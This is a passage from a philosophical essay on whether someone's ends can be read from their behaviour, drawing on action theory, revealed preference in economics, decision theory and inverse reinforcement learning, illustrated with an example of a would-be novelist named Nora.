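Starting from the premises is no easier. We could ask the man what he intends, but his answer is also behaviour, and we would have to take it as aimed at telling us the truth. We could wait to see whether he presses the button, but that is evidence of his intention only if we take the pressing as aimed at ringing the bell. Von Wright concluded that intention and action are conceptually linked. Raatikainen explains that a cause and its effect, by contrast, are conceptually independent.

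This argument is better than Melden's, but it could be taken to support two different conclusions. The first, which is very plausible, is that we could never verify anybody's intentions without treating some of their behaviour as aimed at something. The second is that we can't verify a particular intention without treating the very action it calls for as aimed at its end. This doesn't follow, because Nora's friend could infer her end from her refusal of a promotion, without looking at the writing, as long as the friend took the refusal as aimed at the novel.

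Von Wright also limited the argument himself. He imagined a man who has resolved to kill a tyrant and stands in front of him with a loaded revolver. Nothing restrains him, and he hasn't changed his mind or forgotten what he came for, but he doesn't shoot. Von Wright accepted that such a case is conceivable and concluded that the action does not necessarily follow from the premises. The inference becomes conclusive only once there is an action to explain. His view therefore doesn't support inferring from Nora's empty mornings that she has no such intention.

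### What Davidson's reply leaves open

Davidson answered Melden in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He held that a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude to actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind, and that the attitude and belief together cause the action. His main argument starts from the fact that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without acting for that reason. A man might want to lose weight, believe that exercise would help, and exercise, but only to please his doctor. If he instead exercises *because* he wants to lose weight, Davidson saw no way to explain that "because" except as a causal one.

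He then argued that the conceptual tie holds between descriptions, whereas causation relates events however we describe them. Suppose event A caused event B. If we describe A as "the cause of B", then "the cause of B caused B" is true by its meaning alone, but A still caused B. Similarly, when we call an injury a burn, we already mention its cause. So my wanting to turn on the light can cause my turning it on, even though we name the desire after the action.

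Davidson did not think the lack of laws about wanting was a difficulty for the view that desires cause actions, either. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting page 5 events with page 13 events, though a law that uses other concepts may cover the case. Similarly, any law connecting a desire with an action might be stated in the terms of neurology or physics. *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990) goes further and argues that von Wright's own pattern of inference is a causal principle.

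Davidson's reply succeeds against the claim that intentions cannot be causes, but it does much less to show how we find out what someone's intentions are. In one of his examples, a man poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Davidson says the man may be wrong about which motive made him do it. If motives are causes, there is a fact about which one moved him, but the poisoning looks the same either way, and his own account is unreliable. Even if an intention is a distinct cause of the action, von Wright could still be right that nobody can detect it without reading some behaviour as purposive. Davidson's later work on interpretation starts from much the same thought.

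### The dispositional definition

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker defined wanting something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Michael Smith has defended a similar definition, on which a person who wants something is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring it about. Both definitions must mention beliefs because people act on false ones. For example, Korsgaard's woman with the glass of vinegar wants a martini, although nothing she is doing will produce one.

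Because Smith's definition mentions beliefs, it also helps to exclude tics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a woman who is disposed to stutter. Her disposition doesn't depend on any belief about how to stutter, so Smith's definition doesn't imply that she wants to. Dennis Stampe found a harder case. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and the thought makes her so nervous that she serves that way. Her belief produces the action, but she doesn't want to double fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau can exclude this case because they take desires to be states whose *function* is to produce actions, and producing double faults is not the function of the player's belief.

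On the dispositional definition, Nora can want to write without writing, as Janet could want a mango and stay at home, but she must have some tendency to write. If a free week, a broken phone and a publisher's deadline would all leave her reading the news, then she doesn't want to write. This gives her friend more evidence than the mornings alone, since the friend can ask what Nora does on holiday. But the test is less strict than it looks, because the disposition holds only other things being equal. If Nora spends her holiday asleep, a defender of the claim that she wants to write can always say that she wanted sleep more.

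The words "whatever she believes" are also a problem. Finlay's husband could get the sapphire ring only by stealing it. His honesty may suppress a tendency to steal it, or he may have no such tendency, because he was only ever disposed to get a ring in certain ways. Someone can want a glass of milk without being at all inclined to drink the only milk in the house, which is sour. If desires can be selective in this way, a person who refuses the only means she has may still want the end and feel no conflict.

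The definition may also count too many things as desires. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything. Quinn thought this state gave the man no reason to turn on radios. *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), a blog post on Stalnaker's definition, discusses Graham Oddie's version, in which a demon has planted the disposition with a chip in the man's brain. Smith replies that the disposition is still a desire. Whether the man acts on it depends on his beliefs about what will turn a radio on and on whether he has a stronger desire, such as the desire not to be shot for touching one.

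Smith may be right that the man has a desire, but it is less clear that turning on radios is one of his ends. It probably is if he plans his route home to pass an electrical shop, even if he finds turning on radios pointless. Burning a roommate's books could likewise be an end for Wallace's spiteful student. But suppose the urge takes him by surprise each time, and he has booked an appointment to have the chip removed. He is still disposed to turn on radios, but he isn't settled on doing so, and his end is to be rid of the urge.

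### Creatures that cannot act

In a well-known thought experiment in *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson tries to separate wanting from any disposition to act. He imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have thoughts, sensations and emotions, but their bodies make any behaviour impossible, and Strawson stipulates that they are not even disposed to behave. Still, one of them might long for sunshine, be delighted when the clouds part and be downcast when they close again. Strawson thinks that she wants the sun to shine. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that the story shows wanting is not at its core a disposition to act, but he finds little argument for Strawson's further claim that wanting is tied to pleasure and displeasure.

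Strawson denies that a Weather Watcher is disposed to act just because she would act if she could. The conditions that trigger a disposition, he argues, can't include turning the thing into an agent. Milligan illustrates the point with a heap of the chemicals found in a human body. If such changes counted, the heap would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if it became a suitable opera-goer. Milligan adds that the triggers can't include new beliefs about what is worth having or about which actions would help. Otherwise, Gandhi would have been disposed to commit serial murder, since he would have tried it if he had come to think it desirable. Someone who would act only after such a change has, at most, a disposition to acquire the disposition to act.

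Milligan reports that some of Strawson's commentators have considered this distinction a quibble, citing Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*. Milligan answers that it matters in ethics because it separates people who are corrupt from people who are at worst weak. The point about Gandhi is convincing, but the ban on new beliefs about means excludes too much. A thirsty walker would drink from a stream if she learned that it was there, but on Milligan's rule she isn't yet disposed to drink from it. Her readiness to use whatever means she learns about is what distinguishes her thirst from a tic.

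Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker defend the dispositional view in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). They imagine Wendy, a Weather Watcher who loves snow and hates rain. It seems plainly true that if Wendy could make herself imagine things, and thought that imagining a snow shower would help to bring one on, she would imagine one. The same conditional about rain seems plainly false. Both conditionals suppose something impossible, and on the usual theory all such conditionals are trivially true, so Döring and Eker reject that theory. They conclude that Wendy has a disposition to act that can never show itself.

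They are probably right about the two conditionals, but Strawson need not disagree. Wendy would summon snow because she loves it. Her love of snow may make the conditional true, in which case that love can't simply consist in the conditional's being true.

### Desire as a role in learning

Timothy Schroeder separates desire from action in a different way. In *The Standard Theory and Its Rivals*, he argues that motivation is neither necessary nor sufficient for desire. He bases his own account on the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine and drives an unconscious kind of learning. Roughly, when something registers as a reward, the system strengthens the connections that led to it, making the same thoughts and movements more likely in similar situations. For Schroeder, to want something is for the representation of it to drive this kind of learning. Acting, feeling pleased and paying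 attention are only common effects of a desire.

Carolyn Morillo drew on much the same science and identified desire with pleasure, which she took to be the activity of the reward system itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence for Schroeder's side: rats that have lost their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, so pleasure and the system's activity seem to be different. A review of Schroeder's 2004 book, *Three Faces of Desire*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more basic objection. In ordinary speech, a reward is something people deserve or work for, and it changes what they do later because they expect more of the same. The reward of learning theory needn't involve any expectation. If the word has two meanings, discovering what reward is in learning theory doesn't show what it is to be given something one wants.

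If Schroeder is right, Nora could want to finish her novel while learning not to write it. A finished book might be enormously rewarding, but she never gets that far, whereas reading the news gives her a small reward every morning and strengthens the habit. Her desire would be a fact about what can teach her, so in principle someone could discover it without asking what she is disposed to do, which would make it independent of means in a real sense. But she would also want the news in the same sense, and the learning would not show which of the two she is settled on.

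### From wanting to pursuing

Strawson says that the Weather Watchers do not believe they can change the weather. Döring and Eker think this is why they only *wish* for sunshine, since on their account nobody can desire something while thinking that nothing she could possibly do would help to bring it about. This is doubtful as a rule about the word "desire", because bereaved people want somebody back, as Milligan observes, and know that they can do nothing about it. But it is a sensible condition on having an end, because a mourner who knows she can do nothing to bring her husband back is not aiming at his return.

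A false belief about what she can do doesn't seem enough to give a Weather Watcher an end. Suppose Wendy thinks that she can bring on snow by picturing it, and means to do so at noon, but when noon comes no picture forms. She differs from a patient who tries to lift his arm, not yet knowing that he is paralysed, because he can decide to lift it. Deciding is a mental act, and in Döring and Eker's description the Weather Watchers can't perform mental acts either. At most, the thought of picturing snow at noon could come into Wendy's head, along with a strong hope that it will happen. It is hard to see what would make this an intention.

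Schroeder's committee example comes closer to being a problem for the view that having an end is just being disposed to act for it. A man wants a committee to decide in his favour *without any intervention from him*, so it would make no sense for him to take steps to bring this about. Döring and Eker reply that he must still refrain from ringing the members, and that if he hears a well-connected uncle is about to ring them, he will ask the uncle to stop. The committee's unprompted approval can therefore be his end, and he pursues it by not interfering. But until he hears about the uncle, he may behave exactly like a man who doesn't care what the committee decides.

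None of these cases supplies an end without a disposition to take means, though some may supply a desire without one. But the disposition needn't be the whole of the end. Owens (2014) defends a broader view, on which having an attitude consists in being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. Applied to ends, this view would include the planning habits Bratman describes, and it would explain why the man who has booked an appointment to have his chip removed doesn't have turning on radios as an end. It would also let Nora's friend count Nora's envy of other novelists and her refusal of the promotion, as well as her pages. But thoughts and feelings alone wouldn't give Nora the end. If she daydreamed about the finished book and envied everyone who had written one, but wouldn't write under any circumstances, she would be in Wendy's position, except that nothing would be stopping her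 from writing.

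## Can conduct reveal ends when beliefs and errors are also unknown?

Even if having an end involves being disposed to act for it, Nora's friend may not be able to discover her end by watching what she does in many different circumstances, because her dispositions also depend on her beliefs. If Nora spends a month of mornings reading other people's novels, she could be working on her own novel or avoiding it. Her friend could make that month fit almost any end by crediting her with suitable beliefs. If Nora may also be bad at working out how to pursue her ends, her friend has to guess at her ends, beliefs and errors from a single record of behaviour.

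Economists have studied this problem closely, because many of them hoped to learn what people want from their purchases and bets alone.

### Samuelson's programme and its critics

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without mentioning utility, a measure of how much people want things. Economists at the time widely thought utility could not be measured, as Beck explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024). Samuelson started instead from a consistency condition on purchases. Roughly, if someone buys tea and bread when she could have afforded coffee and cake, she should not buy the coffee and cake on another day when she could afford the tea and bread. Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition in 1950 and showed that anyone who meets it buys as if she were maximising some utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct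 such a function from a finite list of purchases, so an approach meant to avoid utility could be used to calculate it.

An economist can use the constructed function to predict what someone will buy next, but it is less clear that the function describes what that person wants. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large apple. The second asks which one the first would have taken, and he says the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. But the first boy might have taken the small apple out of good manners while wanting the large one, and his choice would have looked the same as if he had wanted the small one.

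Daniel Hausman objects that people's choices depend on both what they want and what they believe, so nobody can infer their wants from their choices without assuming something about their beliefs. In a case that Beck takes from Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that she likes wasabi by the spoonful would probably be wrong about what she will eat next.

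Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon revealed preference. In his view, its defenders were right to want economics to be testable, but wrong to think that this meant avoiding all reference to unobservable states of mind. The problem with revealed preference is especially clear in games where one player moves first and the other then settles the outcome. The first player must prefer some outcomes to others, or she would have no reason to favour one opening move over another. But she never chooses among those outcomes herself, and her opening move depends on what she expects her opponent to do.

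In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) accepts that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but only to describe their options. If Sam's choice is described as "a spoonful of what she took to be avocado cream", her preference can still be nothing more than a pattern in her choices. Beck reports that Thoma requires such descriptions to fit what the agent believes about her options and to include any feature she perceives that would change her choice. For example, if someone drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, the economist should treat "coffee before a meeting" as a separate option.

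Beck objects that a feature which would change someone's choice is a feature she cares about, so an economist who looks for such features is in effect investigating her motives. Thoma could answer that the economist only needs to see that the meeting makes a difference, not why. That seems fair if the aim is to predict what people will drink. It doesn't help Nora's friend, who would have to know Nora's beliefs before she could describe the options. The "preference" for the news that she ended up attributing to Nora would only summarise what Nora did in the mornings. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma argues that people rarely form such detailed preferences before they choose. If so, people don't usually mean preferences of this kind when they talk about someone's ends.

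*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends the opposite view, that preferences and beliefs are real in the way that electrons are. On this view, choices are evidence of what is in people's minds, and the question is how much we can infer from them.

### Two accounts of the same bets

Bets seemed to offer a way to discover a person's beliefs separately from her ends. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that the terms on which a person would bet on an event reveal how probable she thinks it is. In 1954 Leonard Savage gave this idea a foundation by showing that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Only one set of probabilities seemed to fit her choices, so an observer could use those probabilities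 to work out what she wants.

Suppose an agent prefers a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays £10 if it stays dry. On Account A, she thinks rain is more likely, and money is worth the same to her in any weather. On Account B, she thinks it will probably stay dry, but money is worth 3.5 times as much to her in the rain, perhaps because she would need a taxi home.

| | Chance of rain | Worth of £10 in rain | Worth of £10 if dry | Value of rain ticket | Value of dry ticket |
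|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Account B | 0.3 | 35 | 10 | 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

On both accounts the rain ticket is worth 1.5 times as much as the dry one. More generally, suppose a bet pays one sum if it rains and another if it stays dry, and let *u* and *v* be what those sums are worth to her on Account A. The bet is then worth 0.6*u* + 0.4*v* on Account A and 0.3 × 3.5*u* + 0.7*v*, or 1.05*u* + 0.7*v*, on Account B. Every such bet is therefore worth 1.75 times as much on Account B as on Account A, so the bets rank in the same order on both, and her choices among them cannot show which account is correct.

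We could construct a similar account for any other chance of rain between 0 and 1. The general method in Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019) is to replace the probability *p* of each state of the world with another probability *q*, and multiply the utility of everything in that state by *p*/*q*. Here we multiply by 0.6/0.3 in rain and by 0.4/0.7 in dry weather, and the first factor is 3.5 times the second. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that money is worth the same in every state, and the agent's bets could not confirm that assumption.

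Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used exchange rates to draw attention to this problem in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). In a version based on Baccelli's figures, a crown will be worth one mark if a treaty passes and half a mark if it fails. A trader is indifferent between a bet that pays 100 crowns if the treaty passes and one that pays 100 crowns if it fails. If crowns are worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks the treaty has an even chance. But if the prize is 100 marks, she will prefer to bet on failure, because 100 marks will buy 200 crowns if the treaty fails and only 100 if it passes. An observer who assumed that marks, rather than crowns, keep their worth would conclude that she gives the treaty only one chance in three.

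These cases are realistic, since people often care more about money in some situations than in others. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann imagined a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. The man might prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin toss, even if he thought the chances equal, because money would mean little to him without her.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that representations which yield the same preferences can still differ psychologically. Accounts A and B of the rain bets seem to differ in this way, rather than being only two ways of writing down the same preferences. The agent expects to get wet on Account A but not on Account B. Her reasons for wanting the ticket also differ, since on Account B she wants it partly as insurance against being stranded.

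Other evidence could distinguish between the accounts. The observer could ask her whether she expects rain, but would then be relying on her word. Or suppose she could seed the clouds to make rain more likely, and somebody has promised her the same sum whatever the weather. On Account A, the size of that sum doesn't affect whether seeding is worthwhile, whereas on Account B, she gains more by making it rain when the sum is larger. Some decision theorists have concluded that choices can reveal a person's beliefs about an event only if she can influence it.

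Baccelli found an exception. Suppose the bettor thinks that the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and cautiously judges every bet by the least favourable chance in that range. She will then use 0.3 when she bets on rain and 0.6 when she bets against it, and no single change in how much she values money when it rains can compensate for both. Under some further assumptions, an observer could recover the whole range from her choices, though Baccelli warns that it may reflect her caution as well as her beliefs. But the bets of people who simply maximise expected utility, whom decision theorists usually regard as most rational, still leave their beliefs undetermined.

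### When the agent may be making a mistake

Both accounts of the rain bets assume that the agent has reasonable beliefs and acts sensibly on them. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin consider what observers can infer without that assumption.

They describe a woman who bets on a fair coin. Before she has seen any flips, she takes whichever bet pays more on average. After three heads in a row, she can choose a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, or one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. She takes the second, although it pays $2.50 less on average. After three tails, she makes the opposite mistake, preferring a bet that pays more on heads. She seems to believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is due after a run of heads.

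Knowing this helps an observer interpret her other choices. After three heads, she turns down a bet that pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails, and takes one that pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails. An observer who thought she understood coins would be baffled, since she gives up a piece of fruit whichever way the coin lands. But if she expects tails, she is giving one up to get oranges, and she probably likes oranges better. After three tails she prefers to have the oranges on heads, which fits this interpretation. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that her behaviour can reveal her preferences even when it doesn't satisfy them.

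Kőszegi and Rabin's *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) describes Fiona, who bets after six heads as if the chance of tails were 0.55. Her bets reveal a mistaken belief only if we assume that money is worth the same to her however the coin lands. She might instead understand coins perfectly and enjoy betting on tails after heads. As in the rain example, she would also make the same bets if she believed the chance was 0.5 and valued money 1.22 times as much when the coin lands tails. Kőszegi and Rabin consider such preferences "wacky" and prefer the gambler's fallacy because it also explains what people do in other settings. That is a good reason, but it relies on evidence beyond Fiona's bets.

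Kőszegi and Rabin hold that any pattern of behaviour is consistent with perfect rationality if the observer credits the agent with strange enough preferences. Their most extreme example is someone who always chooses cake over a painful death. Her choices are consistent with the possibility, which common sense rules out, that she would be happiest if somebody forced the death on her and prefers cake only when she has the option. Asking her to choose between having the option and not having it wouldn't help, because that choice would also give her a way to avoid death.

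A less fanciful example is a man who always shares when he can. He may enjoy helping, or he may give only to avoid feeling guilty and wish that nobody had asked him. Nora, for her part, has never installed a program to block the news sites. She may not care enough about the novel to bother, or she may expect each evening that she will be stronger in the morning. She may also know that she is weak and hate to admit it. These explanations involve different ends and different errors, but they all predict that she won't install the program.

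Observers can learn more about an agent's ends by holding some things fixed. In an experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues that Kőszegi and Rabin discuss, long-term heroin users put a real-money price on a future dose of a substitute drug. Those not craving the drug at the time offered less than those who were, although all were buying for the same future situation. This suggests that people misjudge their future cravings. If so, someone who becomes addicted need not have accepted addiction in exchange for pleasure.

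In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) questions whether there is always a "true preference" behind people's mistakes. People may combine the many things they care about into an overall judgment only when they have to choose or answer a question. Baker's doubt about whether he really wanted the CD more than his fifteen dollars is similar. This idea is plausible for a choice between apples and oranges, but less so for someone who has turned down a promotion for the sake of a book, since she has already had to weigh the book against other things.

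### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a more general result about ends and errors. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's ends from its behaviour.

Their theorem uses three definitions. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every situation. A *reward function* represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* is any rule that turns reward functions into policies, and it includes all the agent's good sense, biases and errors. An observer who knows the policy tries to find a reward function and a planner that together produce it.

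The theorem has two parts. First, for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. One example is a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Second, for every planner and every policy it can produce, there is a reward function from which it produces that policy. Watching the agent for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

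Suppose we reduce Nora's mornings to an agent with two possible actions, writing and reading the news, and suppose it always reads. At least three simple accounts fit:

| Planner | Reward for reading | Reward for writing | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Reads, whatever the rewards are |

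The agent may be perfectly rational and want to read, be perfectly irrational and want to avoid reading, or want nothing. The indifferent planner would also read if writing had a reward of 1, so it is compatible with the end Nora says she has. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build all three pairs of planner and reward function for any policy. They also show that if a planner and reward function together fit the agent's behaviour, the reversed planner with the reversed reward function fits it too.

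The accounts in the table are silly, and scientists usually get rid of silly theories by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. In any successful account, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no such account can be much simpler than the policy. But each silly account needs little more than the policy. For the perfect planner, for example, the program only has to add that whatever the policy does gets a reward of 1, and that the planner takes the highest reward. All three accounts are therefore about as simple as any successful account can be.

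A sensible account of a person is probably more complicated. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a sensible account would have to specify its strength in each case. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change her mind, so an observer has to add judgments that go beyond the behaviour. These are good arguments, but they don't prove the claim, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Even if it is false, reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length of the program. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Nora wants to finish her novel and goes about it badly, or wants *not* to finish it and goes about that just as badly.

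The result depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible account was the shortest, but they would first have to know which account was sensible. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring a single planner for all human beings would exclude the indifferent planner, which makes everybody behave alike, but it wouldn't exclude the perfect and perverse planners.

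Yet people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Philosophers have proposed several such assumptions, including the principle of charity. The theorem doesn't settle which of them are right, but it does show that revealed preference theorists also make one when they conclude from Nora's failure to write that she didn't want to.

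### Why Alice called

Looking inside the agent may provide evidence that behaviour doesn't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. He can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means they compare hands and the winner takes the money.

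She may want the money, and call because she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, and call in order to lose, because she has judged from his confidence that he has the tens and hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. Either end explains her call, even though the two require opposite results.

Armstrong and Mindermann then describe two algorithms that Alice might be using. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Anyone who could see which algorithm she was using would seem to know what she wanted.

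For a human Alice, seeing more hands would probably be enough to tell what she wants. The authors point out that we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But suppose we could only watch hands like this one, and found that she calls whenever Bob looks confident. She could be trying to lose to him, or she could want his money and take confidence as a sign of bluffing. She would call in the same hands either way, but she would expect to win only if she wanted his money. Examining the algorithm might reveal this difference.

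Even the algorithm needs interpreting, because somebody chose to label one of its quantities as Alice's chance of winning. If the quantity were really her chance of *losing*, the second algorithm would belong to a woman who wanted money. Nobody has labelled the states of a human brain, so an observer would have to work out what they represent, partly from how they affect behaviour. Internal evidence therefore narrows the choice between accounts, but assumptions are still needed.

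### What further evidence can settle

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the planner is known. A common assumption is that the agent usually takes the best action and makes random errors, with errors that lose more reward being rarer. Even then, it can be uncertain whether the agent values something as an end or only as a means. Suppose someone walks past a bakery every morning on her way to the station. She may like the bakery, or she may just want to catch her train. A reward function that gives her a point for reaching the bakery and takes it away when she leaves predicts the same route as one that gives her points only for catching the train. If the council opened a shorter path that bypassed the bakery, she would have to choose between the bakery and the quicker route.

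Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch made this idea precise in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They showed that if an agent makes random errors of the usual kind, observing it in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of concern for the future, can determine its rewards up to an added constant. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions various kinds of data cannot distinguish, such as demonstrations or comparisons between possible courses of action. Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless because the same actions are best under every remaining reward function, but it can start to matter when the environment changes.

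These results don't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because they assume that the planner is known. Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in 2024 that even a slightly wrong assumption about how an agent plans can lead to large errors about what it wants.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from the behavior of simulated agents with known biases. In one version, they first gave their program the agents' behavior on some tasks along with the rewards for those tasks. In another, they assumed that the agents were close to rational. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but it required an approximate planner, and the approximation reduced accuracy by more than learning improved it.

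How people respond when shown that their choices conflict is another kind of evidence. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could reconsider choices that violated an axiom they had endorsed, and many changed their choices to fit the axiom. This suggests that they saw the original choices as mistakes. But some may have formed a new preference or wanted to look consistent, so the revisions are not conclusive evidence of what they wanted before.

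Nora's friend can use a version of the method with known rewards. The friend can safely assume that Nora wants to keep her job and avoid a fine for a late tax return, and can see how Nora deals with those. If Nora puts off everything until the last possible day, months of idle mornings are only weak evidence that she doesn't want to write the novel, because she also delays things she certainly wants. If she does everything else promptly, the idle mornings are much stronger evidence. This works only if she plans for a novel in much the same way as for a tax return. A tax return has a deadline and a form to fill in, unlike a novel, so her friend should give the comparison some weight but not rely on it alone.

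## How does an interpreter choose between rival accounts of an agent's ends?

Nora's friend has to assume something about what people are like to rule out that she hates the news and always does the opposite of what she wants. Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis each tried to say what that assumption is. All three are interpretationists, because they tie the ends an agent has to the ends a good interpretation would assign it. They disagree about whether the interpreter discovers those ends or helps determine them.

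### Three unknowns

Nora's friend knows what Nora's words mean. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) asks how an interpreter could manage without that knowledge. An interpreter who meets a complete stranger has to work out what the stranger means, believes and wants, and can't settle any one of these before the others. Davidson starts from one kind of evidence, namely which of two sentences the stranger would rather have true. An interpreter could find this out without understanding either sentence.

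To get from these preferences to beliefs, he borrows a method from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. The desirability of a sentence is roughly how welcome the news would be that it is true. A sentence that is bound to be true is no news at all, so its desirability is 0. Given enough preferences, the interpreter can put the other sentences on a numerical scale and then calculate how probable the stranger thinks each one is:

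> prob(*s*) = 1 / (1 − des(*s*) / des(not-*s*))

For example, someone might be equally pleased to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that she will find a quarter in the street, so that both have a desirability of, say, 1. News of a war would be dreadful, say −9,999, while news that she won't find a quarter would hardly bother her, say −0.01. The formula then implies that she assigns a probability of 0.9999 to peace and about 0.01 to finding the quarter. The interpreter can then look for what causes these beliefs. If the stranger thinks a sentence probable when it is raining nearby, and only then, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

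The formula breaks down if the stranger would welcome the news that *s* and also welcome the news that not-*s*, because the result is then no longer between 0 and 1. An interpreter can't measure the beliefs of someone whose preferences follow no pattern. Davidson therefore thinks that interpreters have to follow the principle of charity, which means treating the agent as largely coherent, largely right about her surroundings, and similar to themselves in her main values. In his view they have no alternative to charity, since without it there would be nothing to interpret.

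The principle of charity rules out the account on which Nora always does the opposite of what she wants, because almost nothing she did would make sense. It is less decisive between the accounts her friend takes seriously. If finishing the novel isn't one of Nora's ends, her friend has to explain why she turned down a promotion for it and sincerely says she is set on it. If it is, only the mornings need explaining. That favours the view that it is one of her ends, but Davidson gives no rule for weighing one large failure against several smaller puzzles, so two charitable friends could disagree.

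Davidson says that if two interpretations were equally good, there might be no further fact to decide between them. He compares choosing between them to choosing between grams and ounces. The comparison suits two schemes that describe the same person in different terms, but not the two accounts of the rain bets, which disagree about what the bettor expects.

### The ends an agent ought to have

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the *intentional stance*, which means treating something as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. The method begins with the agent's circumstances rather than its language. The interpreter works out what the agent ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs and situation. She then predicts that it will do whatever would be rational given those beliefs and desires. For people,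 the list of desires starts with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, having children and entertainment. The interpreter can add stranger ends, but she has to explain how the agent came to have each one.

Finishing a novel isn't on this list, so Nora's friend has to rely on what Nora says. Dennett agrees that language lets people have, and reveal, much more specific desires, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of white Burgundy. But he thinks language also makes people sound more definite than they are, because it can press them for details their desires don't include. In his example, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Once people have named something specific, they acquire an interest in getting exactly that. Nora may once have had only a vague wish to write something, which became the end of finishing a novel because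 people kept asking what she was working on.

Once the friend has assigned Nora the novel as an end, she has to see whether it helps her predict anything. It might lead her to expect that Nora will write during a free week, or be distraught if she loses the manuscript. If "Nora likes quiet mornings" predicts everything just as well, the intentional stance gives the friend no reason to keep counting the novel among Nora's ends.

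This makes ends partly a matter of discovery, because the predictions can turn out wrong. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that when we talk about beliefs and desires, we describe patterns in human affairs that persist through all kinds of physical disturbance. Someone who predicted people's movements from physics alone would miss these patterns. But for Dennett there need be nothing else to discover, such as a separate state inside Nora that is her intention. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, discusses his example of a robot that acts just as a woman called Mary does but runs on a program quite unlike her mind. From the intentional stance, the robot has all of Mary's desires. Anyone who thinks an end must play the right part in causing what an agent does will find this hard to accept.

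### What would be reasonable in Karl's place

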